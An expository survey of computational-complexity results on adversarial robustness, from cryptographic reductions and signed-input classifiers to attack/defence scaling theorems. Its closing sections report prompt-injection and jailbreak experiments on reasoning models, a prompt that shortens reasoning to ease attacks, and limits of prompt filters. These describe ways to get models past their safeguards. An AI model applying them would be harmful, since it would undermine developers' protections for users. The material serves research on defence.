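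*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) explains that hash functions raise the same problem. A collision is a pair of different strings with the same hash. If a function turns strings of any length into n bits, there are more strings than hashes, so collisions must exist, and so must a short program that prints one. When people call a hash function collision-resistant, they mean that nobody knows such a program, a condition that is hard to define mathematically. The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* parodies the attempt with a statement that makes confidence in the hash function SHA-512 depend on a rival laboratory's supply of coffee pods.

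### Adding randomness

The usual remedy for hash functions is to treat a hash function as a large family of functions and use a public key to select one at random after the attacker's program is fixed. A collision stored in the program then works only if it happens to be a collision for the selected function. Rogaway objects that real hash functions don't work this way. The US standards institute published a single function, SHA-1, and never indicated that it had chosen the function at random, and SHA-1's starting constants don't look random.

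The remedy fits machine learning better, because training uses random examples and usually random initial weights. In Garg and colleagues' game, the challenger trains the classifier after the attacker's program is fixed, so the program cannot contain failures specific to that classifier. It can still contain a prompt that causes failures in most models trained the same way. If such a prompt works on 60% of them, a program that prints it wins 60% of rounds. This is the right result, since real attackers can also prepare such a prompt in advance.

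The guarantee covers a training method, not any particular model it produces. An attacker who wins 1% of rounds on average might win every time against one model in a hundred, and the company may have deployed that one. The attacker's size also has to include any research people do on the model after its release, such as a year of study by a thousand people.

Randomness can also enter at other points. In the game of *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), an attacker plants a failure in a model, and a defender tries to detect it. The attacker must use a randomly drawn input as the trigger, because an attacker who could choose the trigger could hide the backdoor too easily.

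Drawing a fresh challenge each round can prevent an attacker from relying on stored failures, even if the model never changes. Suppose inputs are uniform 128-bit strings and the attacker may change up to 13 positions. A stored failure helps only if the starting input differs from it in at most 13 positions, which happens about once in 10²¹ rounds. Even a trillion stored failures would cover fewer than one starting input in a billion. Garg and colleagues use this kind of randomness in their construction, where each test example comes with a new signature key.

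For a chatbot, the challenger could draw a forbidden request at random and require the attacker to get that request answered. A stored prompt that works for only one request would then be little use, but the attacker could still store a short phrase that gets most requests answered.

The same weakness affects ciphers with random keys. Bernstein and Lange consider how to tell AES with an unknown key apart from a truly random scrambling of its inputs. One attack that takes very little computation encrypts two fixed inputs, hashes the results with MD5 and outputs the first bit of the hash. Its advantage over guessing is almost certainly above 2⁻⁸⁰, although a naive estimate would be near 2⁻¹²⁸. Adding a well-chosen string before hashing can increase the advantage. Bernstein and Lange also give strong evidence that more elaborate versions of this attack can succeed with high probability in much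 less than 2¹²⁸ time.

Bernstein and Lange stress that AES users need not worry about these attacks, because finding them would be harder than running the ordinary attack that takes 2¹²⁸ time. The standard definitions count the resources needed to run an attack but not those needed to find it. Bernstein and Lange recommend adding a requirement that someone can construct the attack, and measuring the resources it uses by chip area multiplied by running time.

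### Keeping the model fixed

Another remedy is to require the attacker to be a single program that works on systems of every size. Rogaway shows that collision resistance can then be defined without keys, provided the hash function has a version for each output length n. A finite program can store collisions for only finitely many lengths, and an asymptotic definition ignores finitely many exceptions. Garg and colleagues' circuits are not limited in this way, because there is a different circuit for each n and each can store a failure for its own n.

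This remedy does little for a deployed model because it needs an infinite family of models and the developer has only one. Under such a definition, a program that prints a failing prompt for that model would not count as an attack, even if criminals were using it. Bernstein and Lange also advise against this remedy for cryptography.

In *Multi-Collision Resistance*, Bitansky, Paneth and Kalai (2017) allow an attacker to have a few collisions built in. They require only that an efficient attacker cannot find many more inputs with the same hash than its stored information accounts for. A similar definition for models would allow a program that prints ten stored failures, but not a short program that generates a million. It would count a widely applicable jailbreak as a serious weakness, but would be too lenient wherever one failure can cause a catastrophe.

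Rogaway's preferred remedy keeps the hash function and changes the theorem. The usual theorem has the form "if an efficient attack on the protocol exists, then an efficient way to find collisions exists". This is useless for a fixed hash function, because its conclusion is always true. Rogaway instead gives an explicit procedure that turns any attack on the protocol into a program that finds collisions, so anyone who knows how to break the protocol also knows how to find a collision.

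Take a scheme that signs the hash of a message instead of the message itself. Suppose a program A sees signatures on some messages and then forges one on a new message. If the new message has the same hash as an earlier one, the two messages are a collision. If not, A has forged a signature on a new hash value and has broken the underlying signature scheme. Rogaway writes out a program C that runs A and looks for the collision, and a program B that runs A and uses the forgery. Their chances of success satisfy

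> Pr[B succeeds] + Pr[C succeeds] ≥ Pr[A succeeds]

If A succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of B and C succeeds 5% of the time or more, and neither takes much longer than A. B and C only need to run A, so the argument holds even if nobody understands how A works. Rogaway's examples of such an attacker include a sealed device and a human brain, and an AI system that searches for failures would also fit.

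The procedure has to be explicit. Bernstein and Lange recount an objection that Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes raised to a security proof for another authentication method, NMAC. The proof showed that if a fast attack on NMAC exists, so does a fast attack on the hash function inside it, but it gave no fast way to find the second attack from the first. So the best attack anyone could find on NMAC might be much faster than the best anyone could find on the hash function.

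With an explicit reduction, the claim about a fixed system depends on what people can do now. If nobody finds a collision for a century, Rogaway's theorem implies that the signatures are secure for that century, provided the underlying signature scheme is also secure. The theorem does not identify which hash functions will last that long.

The hashed version of M has a reduction of this kind, because anyone who finds its failing input has also inverted the hash. An ordinary language model has no such reduction, because finding a jailbreak for it does not also solve some other problem that people have long tried and failed to solve.

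## Classifiers whose failures exist but cannot be found

Garg and colleagues showed how to build a classifier whose robustness depends on the difficulty of forging digital signatures, a well-studied problem. They took a classifier that small input changes can fool and added signatures to its inputs, so that anyone who can attack the new classifier efficiently can also forge signatures.

### Signing every input

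Let h be a classifier that gets most ordinary inputs right but makes mistakes when they are changed slightly. In the simplest version, whoever produces the data signs each input x with a private key and attaches the signature σ. The new classifier checks σ with the matching public key. It returns h(x) if σ is a valid signature on x, and otherwise returns ⋆, the symbol for suspected tampering.

Changing σ alone doesn't help an attacker, because the classifier then either answers ⋆ or gives the same label as before. To exploit h, the attacker has to change x to a nearby x′, and the old signature is not valid for x′. No efficient attacker can sign x′ without the private key, but an attacker with unlimited computation can try every signature until one is valid.

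This version departs from the standard machine learning setup because the learner needs the public key, while a learner is supposed to receive only examples. If the learner could have extra information about the task, someone could give it a perfect classifier. Also, only the holder of the private key can generate new examples, but the security game lets the attacker draw as many as they like.

Garg and colleagues solve both problems by making a fresh pair of keys for every example and attaching the public key to the input. Anyone can now generate examples by drawing x, making keys, signing x and throwing the private key away. But an attacker can also make keys, sign x′ and replace the attached public key with their own. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the public key with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy for a decoder to recover the key even if some of its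 bits are wrong. An attacker who can change only a limited number of bits cannot make the decoder return a different key.

### How many changes each attacker needs

Suppose 20 bit flips are enough to fool h, signatures are 300 bits long, and the encoded key takes up 10,000 bits, with a decoder that tolerates errors in 10% of them. An attacker with unlimited computing power flips 20 bits of x, searches for a valid signature on the result and writes it over the old one. This takes at most 320 flips, and usually about 170, since two unrelated signatures agree in about half their positions.

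The classifier has failures within 320 flips of its inputs, but an attacker with too little computation to forge signatures cannot find one even with 1,000 flips. The decoder can correct 1,000 errors, so it recovers the original key wherever the attacker makes the changes, and the attacker still has to forge a signature under that key.

Even this attacker wins whenever h is wrong to begin with, by handing back the input unchanged. To see that they can do no better, suppose they make at most 1,000 flips and the classifier gives a wrong label. The decoder has then recovered the original key, and the submitted signature is valid for the submitted x′. If x′ is the same as x, h was already wrong about x. If x′ is different, the attacker has signed a new message. Therefore

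> Pr[attacker wins] ≤ Pr[h is wrong on an ordinary input] + Pr[attacker forges a signature]

The proof also gives an explicit reduction, of the kind Rogaway recommends for hash functions, that turns an attacker into a forger. The forger takes a public key whose private key is unknown, obtains a signature on one random x, encodes the key, gives everything to the attacker and reads the forgery off the reply. This takes little more computation than the attack itself. Each key signs only one message, so the signature scheme doesn't have to stay secure after many signatures. The classifier contains no secret, so seeing its weights doesn't help the attacker.

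In the general theorem, the encoded key has n bits and the decoder tolerates errors in a fixed fraction of them. A limited attacker therefore fails even with a number of changes proportional to n. An unlimited attacker needs only as many changes as it takes to fool h, plus at most the length of a signature, which grows no faster than a power of log n. Signatures that short require a stronger assumption than ordinary ones do, that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert.

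This gap might only reflect a poor choice of h. Small changes to a picture don't fool people, for example, so a classifier that matched human judgement would resist even unlimited attackers. Garg and colleagues therefore also apply their construction to artificial tasks, designed by other researchers, for which no polynomial-time learner produces a robust classifier if one-way functions exist. On the signed version of such a task, unlimited attackers defeat every efficiently learned classifier on almost all inputs, but some classifier still withstands limited attackers.

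### When the classifier has to answer

A system that reads traffic signs in real time can't respond with ⋆, because the car has to act. Garg and colleagues give another construction for such systems, in which the signature determines the label. The labels 0 and 1 are equally common. An input labelled 1 contains n copies of a valid signature on a message x, while an input labelled 0 contains n copies of a random string that is not a valid signature. Error-correcting codes protect both x and the public key. The classifier answers 1 if at least one of the n copies is valid, and 0 otherwise.

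Without an attacker, this classifier is never wrong. To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker would have to spoil every copy, which takes at least n changes and exceeds the budget. Without the code around x, changing one bit of x would invalidate all the copies at once. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs a single valid signature. A limited attacker cannot forge one, so their chance of winning is negligible. An unlimited attacker can find one by exhaustive search and write it over one of the copies. This works on every input labelled 0, so the risk against unlimited attackers is at least 1/2.

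This construction cannot protect an existing classifier. It defines a new task in which the label only records whether a signature is valid, and the classifier's output does not depend on what x means.

### From robustness back to hardness

Both constructions assume that signatures are hard to forge. Garg and colleagues also proved a converse, that this kind of robustness implies hardness. Suppose that training takes polynomial time, that anyone can efficiently draw examples and measure distances, and that attackers with unlimited computing power win noticeably more often than any efficient attacker can. Then it is possible to efficiently generate logical formulas for which a solution almost always exists but no efficient algorithm finds one with more than negligible probability. This hardness on average is a stronger condition than P ≠ NP.

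For each trained classifier and drawn example, the proof uses a formula whose solutions are the changed inputs that would win the game. Such a formula can be written because checking a proposed attack takes polynomial time. If unlimited attackers win 90% of rounds and efficient ones win at most 2%, then 90% of the formulas have a solution, but an efficient solver finds one for at most 2% of all the formulas.

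The next step combines many formulas into a bundle, which counts as solved if at least 46% (halfway between 2% and 90%) of its formulas are solved. Almost every bundle then has a solution. If an efficient solver succeeds on a fraction q of the bundles, anyone with a single formula could hide it at a random place in a bundle they made and use the solver to solve it at least 0.46q of the time. Since this cannot exceed 2%, q is at most about 4.3%. Requiring solutions to many bundles at once makes an efficient solver's chance of success negligible.

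Each formula contains a full description of the classifier, so the argument is about white-box attackers. A gap can exist against black-box attackers without any assumption. Even if the model M stores its failing string z in plain form, a black-box attacker needs about 2¹²⁷ guesses to find it.

Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap also implies one-way functions. The difficulty is that whoever generates the formulas does not know their solutions, whereas a one-way function lets one generate hard problems together with their answers. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* contains a related result that any learning task with a transferable attack, meaning a procedure that beats every defender within a size limit, yields a cryptographic primitive.

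### Where failures cannot be hidden

For some input distributions, attackers can efficiently find nearby failures of any classifier. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved this for product distributions, in which each position of the input is independent of the others, as in uniformly random bit strings. They measured distance by the number of changed positions. Concentration of measure already implied that most such inputs have a failure nearby, and their theorem gave a polynomial-time method of finding one.

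The attacker needs only black-box access to the classifier, a supply of random inputs and a way to look up correct labels. Labels are unnecessary if the aim is just to change the classifier's answer. The attacker works through the input from left to right and keeps an estimate of the chance that the classifier would fail if the remaining positions were random. To get this estimate, they fill in those positions at random many times and count the failures. At each position they do one of the following:

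1. If some value would raise the chance of failure by at least a set amount, they write in the best value.
2. If the existing value would lower the chance by at least that amount, they replace it with the best value.
3. Otherwise they leave the position alone.

After the last position, nothing is random, so the input is either a failure or not. The replacements raise the chance of failure, while the small effects of the untouched positions mostly cancel out.

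To raise the error rate from μ to ρ on inputs of length n, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attacker needs an average of at most

> (2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

changes. To go from 1% to 99%, that is about 460√n, which is less than n only when inputs have more than about 212,000 positions. With a million positions, the bound is 460,000 changes, or 46% of the input.

A year later, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, reduced this greatly by measuring changes in the chance of failure as ratios instead of differences. The attacker intervenes whenever a position would multiply or divide the chance by at least e^λ, for a small number λ. This prevents the chance from falling to zero, after which no failure would be reachable. A rule based on differences can allow that fall when the initial chance is very small.

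The number of changes follows from tracking the logarithm of the chance, which has to rise from ln μ to 0. Each replacement is worth at least λ, and random drift costs at most λ²/2 per position on average. If T is the number of replacements, then

> λ · E[T] ≤ ln(1/μ) + nλ²/2

The best choice of λ is √(2 ln(1/μ)/n), which gives an average of at most √(2n · ln(1/μ)) changes. For an initial error rate of 1%, this is 3.03√n, or about 3,000 changes in a million positions. The average distance to the nearest failure is at most 1.52√n by the earlier concentration argument, so an efficient attacker needs at most twice that bound on average. The proof has to allow for errors in estimating the chance, especially when it is tiny, but these hardly affect the total.

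Etesami and colleagues proved that an efficient attacker must test inputs far from the starting point, even though the failure they submit is close to it. An attacker who tries random small changes, or who fixes the list of queries in advance, needs exponentially many queries in the worst case.

These polynomial-time attacks are not necessarily practical. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's bound on the running time grows with the twelfth power of n. For a million bits and an increase in error from 1% to 99%, the bound is about 10⁹² steps, ignoring a constant factor. Better algorithms may need far fewer steps, but the theorem rules out only asymptotic claims of computational robustness for these distributions.

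The results for other distances are less complete. Etesami and colleagues found an equally good attack for Gaussian inputs when distance is the sum of the absolute changes. For Euclidean distance, their attack moves an input by about n^(1/4), times a power of log n. The nearest failure is typically at a distance that does not grow with n, so under their theorem, limiting an attacker's computation could still make nearby failures harder to find. They also say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

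The same method works on training data. If a learner mislabels a particular input in a constant fraction of training runs, an attacker can make it do so almost every time by replacing roughly √m of the m training examples, using only correctly labelled replacements. But to decide which examples to replace, the attacker has to rerun training many times, which would take a great deal of computation for a large model.

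Much of this work grew out of research on coin tossing, in which n people each send a message and the messages together determine a random bit. An attacker who alters a few messages to control the bit faces the same mathematical problem as one who alters a few positions to cause a failure. In *Polynomial-time targeted attacks on coin tossing for any number of corruptions*, Etesami, Gao and colleagues (2021) studied attackers who may replace up to k messages, for any k.

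These attacks fail on signed inputs because the parts of a signed input are not independent. After changing x, the attacker can't fill in the rest of the input at random, because the rest must include a valid signature on the changed x. Etesami and colleagues extend their theorem to inputs with dependent parts, but their attacker intervenes while the input is still being produced. In the signed task, this would mean changing x before the signer signs it.

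### Natural tasks

One objection is that Garg and colleagues designed their task to produce this result, and that its robustness comes entirely from the signatures. They accept that they proved only that such a task exists, but point out that nobody had previously proved that hardness could help robustness. They also argue that the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its size, so computationally limited attackers may be much weaker than unlimited ones on other tasks too. This is weak evidence, because gradient descent finds adversarial examples for ordinary networks after trying only a tiny fraction of the possible changes.

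A camera that signs its photographs would come close to the construction in practice. A classifier that accepted only signed photographs would reject any picture altered after signing, which would stop attacks that adjust individual pixels, but it would also reject pictures that had only been cropped or compressed. It would not stop an attacker who put a misleading sticker on a road sign, because the camera would still sign the resulting photograph.

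Signatures help even less when the attacker writes the whole input. If each input comes with its own fresh key, an attacker can write any prompt, sign it and attach the matching public key. A single fixed key would exclude strangers, but a public chatbot has to accept their prompts. The construction therefore suits systems whose inputs come from a trusted source but could be tampered with in transit.

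More recent constructions are also purpose-built. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* adds a cryptographic tool to a simple task about lines and points on a circle, in this case to make an attack possible. Gluch and colleagues use signatures, encryption and compact proofs to build two tasks that separate two kinds of defence. In both tasks, every input includes public cryptographic parameters alongside its content.

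*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) studies more general classes of classifier and relies instead on geometric conditions under which small changes rarely alter a classifier's answer, so this robustness does not depend on the attacker's computing power. Garg and colleagues left open whether an image classifier can be more robust against computationally limited attackers than against unlimited ones, and no published construction appears to have settled the question.

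## How computing limits affect the defender

Limits on computation can protect a classifier, as when inputs carry signatures, but they also constrain whoever trains it. A robust classifier may exist for a task but take too long to find or run.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why small changes fool every known classifier:

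1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. A reasonable amount of data is enough, but finding the classifier takes too much computation.
4. An efficient method exists, and nobody has discovered it yet.

Small changes to images rarely fool people, which is evidence against the first explanation. Bubeck and colleagues gave evidence against the second by proving that when robust classifiers exist, relatively few examples are often enough to pick one out. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates and one of them is perfectly robust. If an attacker can fool a candidate on more than 1% of inputs, the probability that the attacker fails on all of 70,000 random examples is below 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about e⁻⁷⁰⁴. Since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about e⁶⁹³, the chance that any such candidate passes this test is at most about 1 in 30,000. The number of examples needed grows only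 with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the method has to test all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, which no computer could do.

For data that a generative network can closely approximate, the bound on the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the network's number of weights times its number of layers. With a billion weights and 50 layers, the bound is tens of billions of examples, so a shortage of data could still be part of the problem for photographs.

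### Easy to learn, hard to learn robustly

To show that computation can be the obstacle, Bubeck and colleagues built a task that defeats statistical-query algorithms, a class that includes most known learning algorithms. Such an algorithm queries only averages over the examples, such as the share of images labelled 1 whose third pixel is bright, and gets answers accurate to within some τ. Gradient descent belongs to this class because a gradient is an average over examples. Answering T queries takes about T/τ² examples.

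Inputs in the task have d coordinates. In most directions, their values follow a bell curve. In a few hidden directions, the value x instead clusters around certain points, which differ between the two labels. Bubeck and colleagues chose these points so that the averages of x, x², x³ and so on, up to a high power, match those of the bell curve. Someone who knows the hidden directions can tell the labels apart even after a moderate change to the input. Finding those directions is hard because there are exponentially many possibilities, and each query can detect only a tiny fraction of them.

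This task would be hard even without an attacker. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate that is 0 for one label and a small number ρ for the other. A simple rule can predict the label from that coordinate, but an attacker who can change the input by more than ρ can remove that difference. A robust classifier has to use the hidden directions, and finding them takes exponentially many queries, even if the answers are extremely precise.

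The proof doesn't cover algorithms that use individual examples, such as one that copies the label of the most similar training input. Bubeck and colleagues believe such algorithms also fail, but could not prove it. The robust classifier also tolerates only small changes, of length up to roughly √(log d), while inputs have length about √d. In a million dimensions, ignoring constants, that is a change of about 4 to an input of length 1,000.

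### Tasks built from cryptography

The same researchers and Yin Tat Lee removed the restriction to statistical queries in a second paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018). A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. The paper's task is to tell the generator's outputs from random strings.

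With 500-bit seeds and 1,000-bit outputs, at most one in 2⁵⁰⁰ strings is an output, and a random string almost certainly differs from every output in more than 100 positions. A classifier that checks whether any output lies within 50 bit flips of the input is therefore robust to 50 bit flips. But checking could take 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, and no efficient classifier does noticeably better than guessing. This adds a fifth explanation to the list, which is that a robust classifier exists but would take too long to run.

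To get a classifier that people can run but not find, the paper uses a generator based on the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise the generator's outputs efficiently. Recognising them efficiently without the primes would mean solving a number theory problem that cryptographers assume to be hard. A classifier with the primes built in works well, but a learner would not have them. An extra coordinate again makes ordinary learning easy.

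Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found that the primes in this construction help the classifier recognise an exact output, but not one that an attacker has altered. The classifier has to try undoing every possible alteration and test each result. For a 2,000-bit string, that means about 1.3 billion tests if the attacker changed three bits, and about 3 × 10²⁶ for ten. The efficient classifier therefore tolerates only a fixed number of changed bits, however long the string.

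Degwekar and colleagues repaired the construction with an error-correcting code and a pseudorandom function Fₖ, which assigns each string x a bit that looks random to anyone without the secret key k. To make an example, they draw x and attach Fₖ(x) if the label is 0 or the opposite bit if the label is 1. They encode the result and then add the label as one extra bit.

An ordinary learner can read the added bit, but an attacker can overwrite it. The label then depends on whether the encoded bit equals Fₖ(x). A classifier that contains k can decode the string and check this, even if the attacker has changed an eighth of the bits. A learner without k would have to predict what is effectively a coin toss. This version assumes only that one-way functions exist.

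Under a stronger assumption, Degwekar and colleagues also built a task in which a learner can generate new examples as good as the real ones but still classifies no better than chance under attack. Modeling the data well therefore doesn't guarantee robust classification.

### What a hard natural task would imply

All these tasks are artificial. Bubeck and colleagues said the most important open question is whether something similar holds for natural data, and noted that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is. In the other direction, Degwekar and colleagues proved that any task for which an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn yields a one-way function.

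The proof starts with an attacker whose altered inputs defeat every efficient learner. Applying this attacker separately to inputs labelled 0 and inputs labelled 1 produces two distributions. They must barely overlap, because the robust classifier can still tell them apart. No efficient algorithm can tell them apart, because it would then serve as a learner. Cryptographers already knew how to build one-way functions from such a pair of distributions. If the task has certain other properties, it also gives a weak form of public-key encryption.

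Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result because people get either a robust classifier or new cryptography. They would be very surprised to find cryptography in a task about images, so they suggest, as an optimistic interpretation, that robust classifiers for natural tasks can be learned efficiently if they exist, and that researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm.

I think the theorem supports this only weakly. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so a natural task that produced one would contradict nothing. Degwekar and colleagues also point out that their definition of "hard to learn" is strict. It requires a single efficient attacker that reduces every efficient learner to guessing. The image classifier that keeps 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under known attacks does far better than guessing, which would achieve 10%. Raising that accuracy from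 74% to 99% could require too much computation without meeting the definition, and the theorem would then imply nothing about cryptography.

### Searching for a failure and searching for a model

Even without cryptography, defending can be harder than attacking. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared the two problems for networks with ReLUs. With h_θ for the classifier with parameters θ, they are:

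> attacker: find x′ within distance r of x such that h_θ(x′) ≠ h_θ(x)
>
> defender: find θ such that h_θ(x′) = h_θ(x) for every x′ within distance r of x

The attacker's problem is NP-complete, like the search for a counterexample in exact verification. A proposed θ is much harder to check than a proposed x′, because the defender must certify that no attack on it exists. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether a suitable θ exists is complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ, even if the network must be robust around only one input. Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that would be in NP if every NP problem took a single step to solve. Most complexity theorists believe it is strictly larger than NP.

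The proof builds a network that computes a logical formula, with some of the formula's variables as parameters and the rest as inputs. Making the network robust then means choosing parameters so that the formula behaves correctly for every input. A separate rule specifies which parameters are allowed, because otherwise a developer could often get a perfectly robust but useless classifier by setting all the weights to zero.

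Marro and Lombardi argue that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. The argument is suggestive, but both results concern only the worst case, and in practice gradient descent finds adversarial examples for ordinary image classifiers in seconds. Marro and Lombardi also mention simpler advantages for attackers. An attacker can study the finished model and concentrate on one input, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing accuracy.

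The asymmetry applies when the defender chooses parameters in advance. Marro and Lombardi designed a defence, Counter-Attack, that instead attacks each input it receives. If it finds a different label within distance r, it flags the answer as not robust. If the attack is exact, nobody can get past this check by moving an input by less than r. Running the defence is then NP-hard, while beating it with larger changes is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, which reverses the asymmetry.

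A practical version would use faster, inexact attacks, which can miss a nearby failure. On small networks, the best result from seven such attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest differently labelled input by only 2% to 5% on average.

### When one side has more computation

Complexity classes do not specify how much computation each side has. Gluch and colleagues measure it by circuit size and study what happens when one side has much more than the other. As in their game with a published flagging rule, an attacker wins by causing many errors without noticeably changing the flag rate. In a transferable attack, the attacker sends inputs without seeing any model and still beats every defender within the size limit. In an adversarial defence, the defender first publishes a model and a flagging rule, and withstands every attacker within the limit. In an active defence, the defender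 also publishes a model and a rule, but computes further after the inputs arrive and answers with the result.

Public-key encryption gives a simple transferable attack. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Suppose each natural input contains a public key, the label in plain text, and an encrypted copy of the label. A learner can classify these inputs by reading the plain label. The attacker picks two random bits, writes one in plain text, and encrypts the other as the true label. Efficient defenders cannot decrypt it, so they are all wrong half the time, and they cannot tell these inputs from natural ones.

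For classification, where each input has exactly one correct label, Gluch and colleagues proved that every learnable task has a transferable attack or an adversarial defence. Either some attacker of size about S beats all defenders smaller than roughly √S, or some defender of size about S withstands all attackers smaller than roughly √S.

The proof uses a table with a row for every attacker and a column for every defender of size up to s, where s is a little below √S. Each entry is the defender's score, which is the probability of labelling the attacker's input correctly plus the change in the flag rate. If both sides may choose their circuits at random, the minimax theorem gives the table a value. The attacker has a mixture of circuits that holds every defender to at most that value, and the defender has a mixture that scores at least that value against every attacker.

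An optimal mixture might contain far too many circuits to build. But a random sample of k circuits from it does almost as well against all N opponents, if k is at least proportional to ln N. There are roughly sˢ circuits of size s, so ln N is about s·ln s. A mixture of that many circuits, each of size s, has a total size of about s²·ln s, which is why the side using the mixture needs roughly the square of its opponent's computation.

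If the value of the table is low, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack. If it is high, the defender publishes an ordinarily trained classifier f and uses its own mixture, B, to check inputs. The defender tosses a private coin to decide whether to flag the inputs that B flags or those on which B and f disagree. An input that fools f will usually either be flagged by B or get the correct label from B, which then differs from f's. Either outcome makes the defender more likely to flag the input.

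### What the square root leaves open

Ignoring constants, a party with 10²⁴ operations faces opponents with fewer than 10¹². A defender with 10¹³ operations might therefore withstand a transferable attack that works at this scale, and an attacker with 10¹³ might break a defence that does. No conclusion follows about two opponents with 10²⁴ operations each.

The theorem also requires that a circuit of size √S/(4 log S) can learn the task. When S is 10²⁴, that is only a few billion gates. If learning a task takes 10²⁴ operations, S has to exceed 10⁵³, which is far more computation than anyone will have. The theorem therefore describes how attack and defence scale, but the developer of a large model can't use it to predict which side will win.

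The guarantees are also modest. With one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on at least 21% of its inputs and changes the flag rate by at most two percentage points. The alternative is a defence under which any attacker who causes errors on more than 54% of inputs also changes the flag rate by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the defender flags about half of all natural inputs, detecting a 0.1-point change takes about a million inputs.

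Based on an earlier version of the theorem, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* gives the rule of thumb that computation of about T² is enough to build a defence against an attacker with computation T, whenever a defence exists. That version included a third possibility, a watermark, which is a hidden failure that lets a model's owner prove ownership. Gluch and colleagues showed that the other two possibilities are enough when the gap in computation is quadratic. More computation doesn't always give a side the advantage, since *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* also constructs a task on which an attacker beats every defender while using fewer resources.

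### Tasks with many valid answers

The defence in the classification theorem relies on each input having only one correct label. A chatbot can answer most questions in many acceptable ways, so if B and f give different answers, both may be right. Gluch and colleagues constructed a generative task for which the theorem's conclusion fails when the gap is slightly less than quadratic. They assume that several advanced cryptographic tools exist.

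The task is based on a long calculation that nobody can speed up much by running steps in parallel. An input contains the state of the calculation after ℓ steps, with a short proof that the state is genuine. A correct answer is any genuine state at least √ℓ steps further on. Half of the inputs are encrypted, so the defender can't see how many steps the calculation has run.

Suppose a developer uses S steps of computation to train a model and then publishes it. The attacker gives the model an early state, then feeds each answer back in. From step ℓ, a correct answer moves the calculation forward by at least √ℓ steps, so after about 2√S rounds it would pass step S. The model can't keep answering correctly much beyond that point, because nobody has done the calculation that far. The attacker finds the state on which the model fails, encrypts it, and hides it among ordinary inputs. The attacker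 can check that the model also fails on encrypted states by using inputs with a known decryption key.

An active defender handles this easily by running the calculation for about √S more steps from each state it receives and returning the result. If the state is encrypted, homomorphic encryption lets the defender run the same calculation without decrypting it. An attacker with computation proportional to S can't produce a state much beyond step S, so the extra steps are always enough.

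The task therefore has an active defence, but no defence with the same training budget that publishes a fixed model. It has no transferable attack either, because the active defender's second phase, used on its own, is a small defender that no attacker of size S can beat. Gluch and colleagues don't know whether every generative task has either a fixed-model defence or a transferable attack at a fully quadratic gap, or whether the classification theorem still holds at a smaller gap.

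This advantage exists partly because the published model must run in far fewer than √S steps per input. If it were allowed √S steps, the developer could publish the active defence itself. For classification the advantage disappears, because the defender can use the active defence as the checker B and flag any disagreement with the published model.

Many developers guard a large model with a filter that uses less compute, instead of using more compute on each answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a cryptographic assumption, there are some language models for which no prompt filter much weaker than the model can catch every harmful prompt while letting harmless ones through.

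### Experiments with longer reasoning

Reasoning models also do extra computation after an input arrives, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes attacks harder, using OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, the attacker planted instructions on a web page that the model was reading. For most attacks of this kind, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer, although nobody had trained it against them.

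Longer reasoning helped less where the rules were vague. When an attacking model could rephrase harmful requests, it usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to the vague rules. The attacker removed any sign of bad intent, and the target's answer often didn't break its policies, but the automated grader still counted it as a successful attack. They also found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and so made it easier to attack.

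Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the next three and 22.6 at the highest. The extra reasoning roughly doubled the attacker's work, a much smaller increase than cryptographers expect from a longer key.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on twelve open-weight models. They controlled the length of reasoning by cutting it off or by adding the word "Wait" to prolong it. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Longer reasoning made no clear difference for harmful requests.

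More reasoning can make a model less robust if the attacker can read it. Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret. The chance of a leak is then about 1% after 100 tokens and about 80% after 16,000. In tests that counted any malicious content in the reasoning as a failure, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. How much this matters depends on the specification. A leaked password is a failure wherever it appears, but a planted instruction that the model mentions and then ignores may be harmless. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem if the model can use tools while it reasons, because it may take a harmful action before it answers.

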